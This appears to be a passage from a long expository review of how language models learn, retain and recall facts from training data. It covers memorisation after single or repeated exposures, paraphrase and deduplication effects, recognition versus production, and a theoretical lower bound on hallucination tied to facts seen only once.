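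In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how much text it takes to keep a fact from decaying in this way. They took four of Chang and colleagues' invented passages and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 updates, a program checked the probability the model assigned to the facts, and inserted more paraphrases if it was below a rising target and fewer if it was above. By the end, the model answered 25 per cent of the questions about the passages correctly, after about 6.5 million tokens of paraphrase for each passage, which amounts to thousands of documents. The program kept the probability up throughout training, including the early part, when most of the effect was bound to fade, so a better schedule might need far fewer documents, though still many more than one.

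### Passages that a model seems to have memorised in one reading

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) argue in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* that when a model seems to have learned to recite a text from a single occurrence in its corpus, this is probably an illusion.

They tested two models from the open Pythia family, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each test used a 256-token passage from web pages newer than the models' training data. They put the passage into the first batch, trained for 200 updates, and every ten updates prompted the model with pieces of the passage of 8 to 64 tokens. The score was the longest stretch of the true continuation that the model produced by greedy decoding.

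The score peaked between 25 and 100 updates after the exposure. At the peak, with a batch of 128 sequences, the 6.9B model reproduced only 12 ± 3.7 tokens, less than a typical sentence. The reproduced passages were shorter with larger batches, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model of this size or smaller is extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage from one reading in pretraining.

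Two details of the test suggest that even 12 tokens overstates what one reading leaves in the weights. The experimenters started with a fresh optimiser, which they note elsewhere gives the first few batches an unduly large effect. When they repeated the test with the tokens of each passage shuffled, the models reproduced only about 5 tokens, whatever the batch size. Much of the 12 therefore probably came from the models' general ability to continue English text. That ability doesn't help a model produce "Oslin", a name that nothing else in the language predicts.

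Huang and colleagues also looked at the apparent exceptions. Of the sequences the 6.9B model memorised in its original training, 94 per cent occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The researchers read the remaining 6 per cent, which seemed much rarer, and found four kinds.

| Kind | Share | Why the model can produce the text |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | It is a standard text, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary |
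| Variation | 21% | The corpus contains near-copies with different spacing, punctuation or wording, which an exact search misses |
| Induction | 17% | It continues a pattern, such as an ordered list of numbers or a repeating sequence |
| Composition | 8% | It combines common patterns according to a rule that the prompt makes clear |

In some of these cases, the training data contained many slightly different versions of the text. In others, a checkpoint saved before the text's only appearance in training could already produce it.

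Bordt and Pawelczyk found strong support for this when they repeated an experiment by Liu and colleagues. They picked 1,000 sequences that an existing OLMo model could complete word for word, many of them software licences and other boilerplate, and removed every exact occurrence from the training data of their new model. The new model still completed 74.4 per cent of them. Since a model can recite a text it has never read in that exact form, its reciting a text that occurs once is poor evidence that one reading was enough.

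An obscure medical fact does not belong to any of the four kinds, because the name of the virus is not in the question, does not continue a pattern, and, by assumption, appears in no other document.

### The trace that remains

A model's weights can retain a trace of a fact even when the model can't state it. The most sensitive measurement of this so far comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, which covers 50 billion tokens, and inserted real documents that the model had not been trained on before. These came from 4,832 pairs of research papers, Wikipedia pages or posts from a question-and-answer site, matched for length and for how well the model already predicted them. The researchers randomly chose one document from each pair and inserted it once. They then compared the result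 with the Allen Institute for AI's original run, which was identical apart from the insertions.

At the end of the stage, reading a document had raised its log probability by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. The effect is real, since the document the model had read gained more than its partner in 85 per cent of the pairs, but it is tiny. On average, it multiplies the probability of each token by about 1.02, which would raise the probability of the Oslin virus from 0.0001 to 0.000102.

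This average is only a loose guide to a single fact. A surprising name should gain more than an ordinary word, because updates are larger for improbable tokens. On the other hand, Banaei and colleagues measured the gain on each document's own text, with the preceding sentences as context, and a user's question provides much less context. They had some research papers in two versions with the same content, one extracted from the source files and one from the finished PDF. When the model had read the first version, only about 35 per cent of the gain carried over to the second, though this estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 10 to 53 per cent.

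Banaei and colleagues also tracked the gains during training. The gain from documents read in the first 4,000 of the stage's roughly 24,000 updates peaked at an average of 0.084 nats per token, and 21 per cent of it survived to the end. The gain from documents read after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.022 nats, but 82 per cent of it survived. Both groups finished at about 0.018. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, so later documents produced smaller gains, but there was less training left in which to lose them. Testing only the finished model would not have shown how much more of the gain from early documents had been lost.

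These peaks are too low because Banaei and colleagues saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates. On average, their first reading came about 500 updates after the exposure, when much of the jump had already faded. The true shares of the jump that survived must therefore be smaller than 21 and 82 per cent.

Bordt and Pawelczyk saw the loss return to the level of a model that had never read the batch, but Banaei and colleagues still found a gain at the end. The results are compatible if the remaining gain is too small to see in a single batch's loss curve. Banaei and colleagues could detect it because they averaged over thousands of matched pairs.

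The log probability of research papers the model had not read also rose by 0.042 nats per token relative to the original run, because most of the inserted text was other research papers. Reading a paper raised its log probability by a further 0.023 nats per token. In this experiment, the model's predictions about a document improved more from reading other documents of the same kind than from reading the document itself.

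Post-training hardly changed the trace. When Banaei and colleagues put the model through the official steps that turn it into an assistant, 89 per cent of the average gain remained. The trace did not get stronger, so post-training of this kind would not enable the model to recall a fact it had learned only faintly.

A much larger trace can also exist without recall. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned one fact from repeated statements and then learned ten others. In 54 cases, the model then failed every question about the first fact, but the statement retained a median of 69 per cent of its original gain in log probability. These facts had received much more training than one reading in pretraining provides.

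Some of what remains may be a trace of the name alone. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, most of them odd in some way. One of them associates joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model was also more likely to call sand, polluted water and human skin vermilion. This effect was larger for words that had been less probable in their text before training, and small for words whose probability had been above one in a thousand.

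"Oslin" would be a very improbable word before training, so reading the document might also raise its probability after questions about other diseases. A rise after "The cause of Varn fever is" would then not prove that the model had connected the virus with the fever. An experimenter would have to check that the probability of "Oslin" had risen less after questions about other fevers.

Sun and colleagues saw this effect after only three presentations of a text, with 20 updates between them. Their batches contained eight examples, so the text made up an eighth of a batch. A document makes up a far smaller share in pretraining, so the result may not hold for a single reading there.

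### Larger models and larger corpora

Most of these results come from models that are small by the standards of 2026, and there is good evidence that model size affects memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted passages, biographies and test questions at random positions in the training data, between 0 and 256 times each. The 8B models memorised more than the 1B models from the same number of copies, and showed memorisation after fewer copies.

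Their results include the clearest case of a single exposure changing a model's answers. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy of a test question with its answer raised accuracy on three tests. One of these was PopQA, a set of trivia questions for which the model has to write the answer itself. A model can therefore sometimes recall a fact it has read only once.

This is weaker evidence for the Oslin virus than it may seem. An insertion at a random point in a run of 100 billion tokens has on average 50 billion tokens after it, less than the threshold Chang and colleagues estimated for a model of similar size, so many of the single copies would not have had time to fade. The gain may also depend on wording. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of questions from another test, the models failed to answer the original questions. A model can also retain some of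 a document's facts without the others, since the models memorised some details of a biography, such as an occupation or an email address, differently from the rest.

Longer training makes a model less likely to memorise a single document. With the same insertions, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues also trained 1B models with all the insertions in one quarter of the run. Insertions in the first quarter were not memorised by the end of training, even though some of the texts had appeared many times. The model memorised more when the insertions came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run.

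Better models may need a smaller jump in probability to memorise a passage. Huang and colleagues found that, after 20 or 40 repetitions, later Pythia checkpoints memorised longer passages than earlier ones of the same size. This is compatible with the finding of Chang and colleagues that the jump does not grow as training proceeds. A better model already gives most of a passage a fairly high probability, so a jump of the same size can be enough to make the right token the most probable one. This helps with ordinary sentences, but much less with an arbitrary name.

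Commercial models have many more parameters than the models in these experiments, which should make the jump larger and the decay slower. But they also train on far more text, most of it after any given document, which gives the jump more time to decay. No single-exposure experiment used a model with more than eight billion parameters, so the size of the trace in the largest models is unknown.

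## How repetition turns a stated fact into a recalled one

Training on a document once raises the probability of a fact in it only slightly, and most of that rise fades as training continues. Repetition can raise the probability until the model answers questions with the fact, but the number of exposures needed varies. In one experiment, a model with eight billion parameters could fill in missing details of a biography after training on sixteen copies. In another, a much smaller model failed to recall facts that had appeared roughly three thousand times in its training data.

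### Early measurements

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the contents of the models' training corpora. For each question, they used a program to count the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the city where the poet was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000.

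Many of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted do not state the fact. When they read a sample of 300, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. If they counted ten documents for a fact, perhaps three or four of them state it.

People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that models don't do badly on those questions just because they are harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

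They also counted documents that mention only the subject of the question. Where subject and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, this count did not correlate with accuracy. So ninety-nine documents about Varn fever that never name the Oslin virus would probably not help a model name the virus, even though they make the disease familiar.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured how repetition affects verbatim memorisation. They gave GPT-Neo models, which have up to six billion parameters, the start of a training passage and checked whether the models produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The passages appeared between 2 and about 900 times in the corpus. The share that a model reproduced rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of copies, and models rarely reproduced passages with only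 a few copies. The largest model's share also rose with the length of the prompt, from 33 per cent with 50 tokens of context to 65 per cent with 450, which is far more context than a user's question provides.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge a model can store in total by training models with up to half a billion parameters on invented biographies. The models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit with 100 exposures. Most obscure facts receive far fewer than 100 exposures.

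### The shape of the curve

These early studies either estimated how often a fact occurred in a corpus someone else had assembled, or used artificial text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They counted a sentence as stating a fact if it contained both the fact's subject and its object, under any of their usual names. A sentence that mentions both the Boeing 747 and Boeing counts as stating who makes the plane, even if it is about something else.

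To test a fact, they wrote one sentence for each possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and checked whether the model gave the true sentence the highest probability. They then fitted a curve to the results:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀/(1 + x)^α)

Here x is the number of sentences that state the fact, and F(x) is the chance that the model picks the right answer. L₀ is an error rate that no amount of repetition removes, and its fitted value is zero. The fitted x₀ is 0.88, so a model picks the right answer 12 per cent of the time when no counted sentence states the fact. The exponent α differs between models and measures how quickly each one learns from repetition. The table gives the values of the curve for the models with the lowest and highest α.

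| Sentences that state the fact | Small GPT-2 (α = 0.084) | Medium Llama (α = 0.120) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

After the first sentence, each tenfold increase in the number of sentences adds about 10 to 15 percentage points to accuracy. The curve underestimates accuracy for very common facts. The small GPT-2 got 83 per cent of facts with at least 1,024 sentences right, but its curve gives only 59 per cent at 10,000 sentences.

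The models differed mainly on rare facts. For facts that appeared in fewer than 1,024 sentences, accuracy ranged from 26 per cent for the small GPT-2 to 33 per cent for the medium Llama, and the medium model of every architecture beat the small one. For facts that appeared in more than 1,024, size no longer gave a consistent advantage, and the small Llama did best, with 89 per cent. All eight models had fewer than half a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for large ones.

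The 17 to 19 per cent figure for a single sentence may overstate how often one exposure teaches a fact, because a model can guess some answers from related text, and choosing from a list is easier than producing an answer. A model could not guess "the Oslin virus" from related text, because nothing else in the corpus points to it.

Repetition can partly make up for a small model. In *Octen-WebGR* (2026), researchers trained models to name the web page that answers a search query. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters 2, 4, 8 or 16 times on each pair of query and page, and the average gain in log probability was 1.50, 2.27, 3.63 and 5.39 nats respectively. Later exposures added less on average, but the total gain was still rising at 16. By then the model ranked the right page first for 67.4 per cent of the pairs, slightly more than a model with 14 billion parameters trained twice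 on each pair.

The small model's total gain passed 4.6 nats between the eighth and sixteenth exposures, enough to raise the probability of the Oslin virus from 0.0001 to the ideal predictor's 0.01. However, the model was being trained only for this task, not on a general corpus.

Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into a general corpus. When the corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, their eight-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, almost always filled in a missing detail correctly if the prompt included the rest of the biography. It succeeded much less often when the prompt gave only the person's name, as a user's question would.

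The number of exposures a model seems to need also depends on how learning is measured. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower this model's loss on it, but the model didn't show any sign of reproducing such passages until there were 16 copies.

Nobody outside the developers can count how often a text appeared in a commercial model's training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used citation counts as a rough substitute, since papers with more citations presumably appear more often. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to recommend 100 computer-science papers from memory and compared each reference with the real one. Among the papers that existed, the accuracy of the reference rose with the logarithm of the citation count. The slope of this relationship changed near 90 citations, and above about 1,200 the model reproduced references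 almost word for word.

GPT-4.1 learned titles and first authors at the lowest citation counts. It learned journal names and page numbers only at much higher counts, and it hardly learned publication years at all. One hundred references are a small sample, and GPT-4.1 chose which papers to name. Still, the result suggests that different details of one document need different amounts of repetition, so a model might learn that a virus causes Varn fever well before it learns which virus.

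### A plateau and a threshold

The curves of Christoph and colleagues average over many facts. The curve for a single fact can look quite different, staying flat for a long time and then rising fast.

*How do language models learn facts?* describes a model with 44 million parameters trained on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace and employer. The researchers generated each biography afresh from sentence templates and tested the model on templates it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a biography.

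The model learned in three phases. In the first, very short phase, it learned how common each value is, such as which employers occur most often. In the second, its loss stayed flat for a long time, matching that of an ideal predictor that has these overall proportions but no information about individuals. In the third, it began to link particular people with their own attributes.

The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The researchers argue that during this time the network builds a mechanism that carries information from a person's name to the place where it predicts the answer. Until that mechanism exists, an error in the answer changes many irrelevant weights and does little to connect the answer with the name.

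They tested this explanation with attention patterns, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier word. They copied the patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau into a new model throughout its training, and the new model had no plateau.

A model on the plateau would answer a question about Varn fever the same way it answers questions about fevers in general. A large model probably builds the mechanism for recalling the causes of diseases early in training, because its corpus describes thousands of diseases. The checkpoints that Chang and colleagues tested had already been trained on at least 170 billion tokens, which may be why the jump after an exposure was no bigger at later checkpoints than at earlier ones.

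Real corpora mention some people far more often than others, so the researchers also tested uneven frequencies. The plateau became shorter because the model could build the mechanism from the people who appeared often and then use it for the rest, but it learned the rare people more slowly. Uneven data left the model with more knowledge overall when training was short or there were many people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally worked even better.

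A model that has this mechanism may still never store a rare fact. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 per cent of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of more people, recalled almost nothing at 30 per cent but reached 80 per cent accuracy at 40 per cent.

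At a share of 20 per cent, the smaller model's recall stayed near zero even when Gu and colleagues trained it for 16 times as long. By then, its training had included about 3,000 biographies of each person, with varying wording.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited capacity of a model. Storing a rare fact lowers the total loss very little, so the capacity goes to general patterns in the web text. The fact becomes worth storing only once its share of the corpus passes a threshold. A larger model has a lower threshold, because it has already learned the more useful patterns and has room left over. In their theory, the threshold frequency f depends on the capacity M as

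f ∝ 1/M^(β + 1)

where β describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 and measured 1.15. At the measured value, a model ten times as large has a threshold about 14 times lower.

On this account, a fact's frequency relative to other text matters more than how many times the model sees it in total. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by discarding some of the training biographies. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from biographies of 1.28 million people. When they kept only 56 per cent of the people and let each appear more often, the model recalled about 40 per cent of the facts in the full set, but it recalled almost none when they kept 62.5 per cent.

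Each fact can have a sharp threshold even though the curve of Christoph and colleagues is gradual. If some facts are harder to learn than others, their thresholds differ, and the average over thousands of facts rises smoothly. Gu and colleagues expect the transitions to be less visible in natural text for this reason. Their smallest models are also tiny, so current models don't necessarily need 3,000 exposures.

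### Why ten paraphrases teach recall better than ten copies

In *Physics of Language Models*, an earlier paper in the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of these people and tested it on questions about the other half. At first, each person had one biography, whose six sentences always came in the same order. The model could reproduce these biographies, but it answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly, according to a companion paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2023). When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

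When a biography is repeated with the same wording and order, the person's employer always follows the same birthday, birthplace and university. The model can lower its loss by predicting the employer from any combination of these details, but a model that relies on them cannot answer a question that includes only the name. When the wording and order vary, the name is the only clue that comes before the employer in every version, so the model has to connect the employer with the name.

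Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the network's internal state at the person's name. The classifiers worked almost perfectly for models trained on varied biographies. For models trained on single biographies, they could read much of the information only later in the text, after the model had processed the other details.

Suppose the Oslin report begins with a hospital and its blood samples. Ten copies of it would mostly teach the model to predict the virus after text about those samples. Ten articles by different writers might share only the names of the disease and the virus, so the model would have to connect the two. The gain from varied exposures also mostly fades more slowly than the gain from exact copies, as Chang and colleagues found.

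Varied wording in documents about other subjects also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several differently worded biographies of only some people in the training data, the model also answered more questions about people with one biography. The many descriptions of well-known diseases may therefore teach a model to store causes under the names of diseases, which would help it recall the cause of a disease that only a few documents describe.

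The benefit of paraphrases depends on model size and batch size. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) finds that repeating the same text helps only up to about 20 exposures, after which the model overfits and its performance falls sharply. With nine paraphrases, performance kept improving up to about 40 exposures. This held for models with at least seven billion parameters, but paraphrases slightly harmed a model with one billion.

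Larger batches, which mix more general text into each update, also prevented the fall. At a batch size of 256, exact copies worked almost as well as paraphrases on questions that required inference. But larger batches hardly helped the models trained on copies to recall the facts themselves. Developers use much larger batches than this, so overfitting to a repeated document is probably a smaller problem in their training than in these experiments.

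A model trained on many paraphrases of a fact may still be unable to answer questions about it if the paraphrases are all statements. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training models on invented biographies and questions about half of the people. One put the questions after all the biographies, and the other mixed the two. Both models learned the biographies, but the one trained on the mixture did over 38 percentage points better on questions about the remaining people. Its internal states for a biography and for a question about the same fact were also much more alike than the other model's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixed training pushes the two formats towards a shared representation, so that the model can answer a question using a fact it learned from a statement.

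*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows how much a model's recall of a fact depends on the form in which it read other facts. The researchers tested 300 facts that the model had read only as statements, asking for them in the form of a list. When all the other facts were also statements, the model recalled none of the 300. When the researchers rewrote 5 per cent of the facts, none of them among the 300, in five other forms of request, recall rose to 38 per cent, and when they rewrote 20 per cent, it rose to 74 per cent. Using paraphrased statements for the 5 per cent raised recall to only 0.3 per cent.

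A large web corpus contains questions and answers about thousands of diseases, so a model trained on one has been trained to answer questions of this kind. If the model has stored the fact about the Oslin virus, a few articles may therefore be enough for it to answer a question about the virus, even if none of them is in question form.

### What deduplication does to the count

Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training because repeated text can waste computation. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept the share of repeated text at 10 per cent and varied how often each document was repeated. The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. At the worst setting, the largest model reached a loss that training without repetition would have reached with about two-thirds of the computation.

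Deduplication can reduce how often a fact appears in the training data. If 400 news sites print the same press release about the Oslin virus, deduplication may leave only one copy. Ten articles about the virus by different writers would all remain. Deduplication therefore mostly removes verbatim repetition, which is the least efficient kind for teaching recall, but the model still loses many exposures to the fact.

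Deduplication also removes copies of documents that say a fact is unknown. Suppose 99 documents call the cause of Varn fever unknown and one states it. If 60 of the 99 are copies of one encyclopedia entry, deduplication leaves 40, and the share of documents stating the cause rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 41. Deduplication can therefore raise or lower this share, depending on which side has more copies.

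In practice, removing duplicates leaves some copies behind. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that a search for exact matches misses a sentence reprinted with different punctuation, even just a curly quotation mark instead of a straight one. A count of exact copies is therefore a minimum for the true number. Carlini and colleagues note that some memorisation occurs with just a few copies, so removing most duplicates does not fully prevent it.

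### Recognising an answer before producing it

A model needs less training to judge an answer that someone else suggests than to produce one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *The Future of Facts*.

One experiment used 150 invented facts, 25 in each of six categories: politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Existing models were trained on ten paraphrased statements of each fact. The experiment included a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

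They then tested each fact with three questions that the models had not seen in training. The models had to name the cure, say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and reject a wrong cure. The recognition score averages accuracy on the right and wrong suggestions, so a model that always answers yes gets only 50 per cent.

Models of both sizes in every family learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. For a time, recognition was well above chance while production was close to zero. This gap usually closed with more training, and faster in the larger models, but the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training. The training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

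Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on unrelated facts. Production collapsed quickly, while recognition declined gradually and levelled off well above production. Recognition stayed higher in larger models and in those trained longer on the original facts. A partly forgotten fact may therefore still affect a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. This fits the earlier finding in *Inside-Out* that a model can rank an answer first without ever producing it.

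In the last phase, the researchers replaced the old answer with a new one in every training sentence and continued training. When asked for the answer, the models then gave the new one and almost never the old one. When asked whether the old answer was correct, they still answered yes, as they did for the new one. No training sentence said that the old answer was wrong, so nothing trained the models to reject it.

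Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effects in commercial models by asking for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, which the web covers to different degrees. The models could neither produce nor recognise the answer for older and less widely reported events. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could produce it.

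For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. When a score was proposed to it, it accepted the right one in 80 per cent of cases and rejected a wrong one in 88 per cent. Suppose two people propose different scores for such a game, one of them correctly, and ask the model about each separately. If its two answers are independent, it would accept only the right score about 70 per cent of the time and only the wrong one about 2 per cent. More reasoning before the answer did not meaningfully change how often the model produced the right score.

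The commercial models also showed a weaker version of the updating effect. When they were asked whether a song held a certain place in the American Billboard chart in a given week, they were worse at rejecting songs that held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting other top-ten songs.

For Varn fever, these results suggest that a model might confirm the Oslin virus as the cause if a user suggests it but never name it unprompted. The training objective gives a reason to expect this. All ninety-nine documents that say the cause is unknown are relevant to the question "What causes Varn fever?", but none mentions the Oslin virus. The only document that contains both names says that the virus causes the disease, so the other ninety-nine have less influence on a question that names both.

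A "yes" would be weak evidence on its own, because models sometimes accept wrong suggestions too. Asking about a few invented viruses as well would show whether the model rejects them. A model's tendency to refuse questions does not protect against accepting wrong suggestions. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small commercial model, refused most requests to produce the less widely covered facts, but did not abstain when asked to judge a suggested answer.

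Davidson and colleagues added their facts to models that had already finished pretraining, in short sentences that state little else. A fact buried in a long article during pretraining would probably need more exposures. Davidson and colleagues did not test a change from "unknown" to a known answer. If such a change works like the updates they tested, a model's answers could affirm both that the cause of Varn fever is unknown and that the Oslin virus causes it.

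### Varn fever with more than one fact document

If k documents name the Oslin virus as the cause and ninety-nine say the cause is unknown, a model that matches these frequencies assigns the virus a probability of k/(k + 99). The table is for a model trained once on each document.

| Fact documents | Probability of the virus | Answer by greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | "unknown" |
| 10 | 9.2% | "unknown" |
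| 99 | 50% | a tie |
| 1,000 | 91% | "the Oslin virus" |

Ten documents stating the fact would not change the user's answer, but the hundredth would change it completely. Raising the fact's probability to 90 per cent would take 891 such documents.

The exposure curves above come from experiments on corpora that do not call the answers unknown, so they cannot be compared directly with these figures. They still give several reasons why a real model's results could differ from the figures.

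With few fact documents, the real probability is likely to be lower than the formula k/(k + 99) gives. A model can predict "unknown" from what it has read about many other diseases, but it has to store the name "Oslin" separately. Ten fact documents spaced evenly through a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be about 1.5 trillion tokens apart. Chang and colleagues estimate that a seven-billion-parameter model loses the gain from an exposure after 87 billion tokens. If the same estimate applied here, ten readings would leave little more gain than one. The formula gives 9.2 per cent for ten fact documents however large the corpus is, whereas Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus.

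The type of document also matters. A thousand copies of one press release would teach the model to complete that press release, but might affect its answer to a question much less. A hundred independent articles could affect that answer more, even though the formula gives them a far smaller share.

Counting documents also ignores how often each one states its answer. A long article might name the virus as the cause twenty times, while an encyclopedia entry calls the cause unknown once. Counting statements instead would raise the fact's share from 1 per cent to 20 in 119, or about 17 per cent. But this overstates the article's effect, because after the first mention, the model can copy the virus's name from earlier in the article. Later mentions therefore have a lower loss and do less to teach the model to name the virus when a question does not mention it.

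## Whether the model says "unknown", gives the fact or invents an answer

A model that does not name the Oslin virus as the cause of Varn fever can either reply that the cause is unknown or name a wrong one. Which it does depends largely on what people write when they don't have an answer.

People sometimes write that nobody knows the answer to a question. Textbooks list unsolved problems, medical articles describe diseases of unknown cause, and anthologies print "Anonymous" in place of a poet's name. But for most questions, people who don't know the answer write nothing. Suppose a retired bus driver named Tilda Brannock was born on 8 March, and only a notice in a local newspaper gives the date. Almost nobody knows her birthday, but nobody has published a sentence saying they don't know it.

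Documents that say a fact is unknown can outweigh one that states it only if people have written them. Nobody has written that Brannock's birthday is unknown, and in the corpus a date nearly always follows the words "was born on". A base model that has retained nothing from the newspaper notice will therefore give almost all its probability to dates, with roughly 1/365 for each. That is the best prediction it can make, but any date it outputs will almost certainly be wrong.

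In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. When they ran it like a base model, without the usual conversation format, it continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. When they asked it in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

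Post-training does not always produce such a reply. Kalai and colleagues asked the assistant DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often a base model produces such errors. The limit depends on how many facts occur exactly once in the training data. Their result extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which did not cover questions or abstentions.

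In the newer version, the training data consist of N examples, each a question with a response. A question is a singleton if exactly one of its responses in the data is something other than "I don't know". The singleton rate is

sr = (number of singleton questions) / N

Varn fever is a singleton by definition because exactly one document answers the question. The ninety-nine that do not answer it don't affect this, but they still count towards N, so they lower the singleton rate.

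The idea comes from an estimate by Alan Turing, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the share of items that occur only once in a sample to estimate the probability that the next item will be new. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents that each state someone's birthday, and 200 of them are the only one to give that person's birthday. Each of those 200 states a birthday that the other 999 documents lack, while each of the remaining 800 states one that another document repeats. Since one document in five gives a birthday found nowhere else in the corpus, about one in five further documents of this kind should give a birthday that the corpus lacks.

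A model that predicts such documents well has to write about those missing birthdays too, and give dates for them as often as the real documents do. It has no information about which date is right, so it is wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate is therefore close to the singleton rate, which is 20 per cent here.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, any training method produces a model for which

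error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in which examples the data contain. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It covers all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and compares their total share of the model's output with their share of the training text. δ should be small for base models, because they tend to be well calibrated.

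The table shows the limit for birthdays when the singleton rate is 20 per cent and δ is zero.

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Lower limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | none |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |

Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this limit. With 100 million examples, a suitable training method would produce such a model with an error rate of at most about 20.1 per cent.

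The proof assumes that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that each correct answer is chosen at random from the possible ones and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) contrast the publication year of *The Shining*, which a model has to learn from text, with the inequality 2.345754 < 8.754, which it can get right from a general rule. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect a model to make more errors when the data contain mistakes or facts have several wordings.

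The earlier theorem also needed strong assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version has an error term that grows with the size of the corpus, so the theorem guarantees nothing when the corpus is large enough. Kalai and Vempala removed this term by adding an assumption about how probability is spread over unseen facts.

The theorem's unavoidable errors concern facts the model has never seen, and the singletons are used only to estimate how many of those there are. A model that recalled Brannock's birthday and every other singleton perfectly would face the same limit, so the theorem does not prove that models forget facts they have seen once. The evidence that real models do forget them comes from training experiments like those of Chang and colleagues. If a model forgets a singleton and then guesses wrong, that error comes on top of the minimum.

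The theorem also gives a reason to expect fewer invented answers about diseases like Varn fever. In a corpus only about such diseases, each with ninety-nine documents that say the fact is unknown and one that states it, the singleton rate would be one per cent. The minimum rate of wrong answers implied by the theorem would then be at most about one per cent. If every document instead stated a different person's birthday, the singleton rate would be 100 per cent, and a calibrated model would have to get nearly all its answers wrong.

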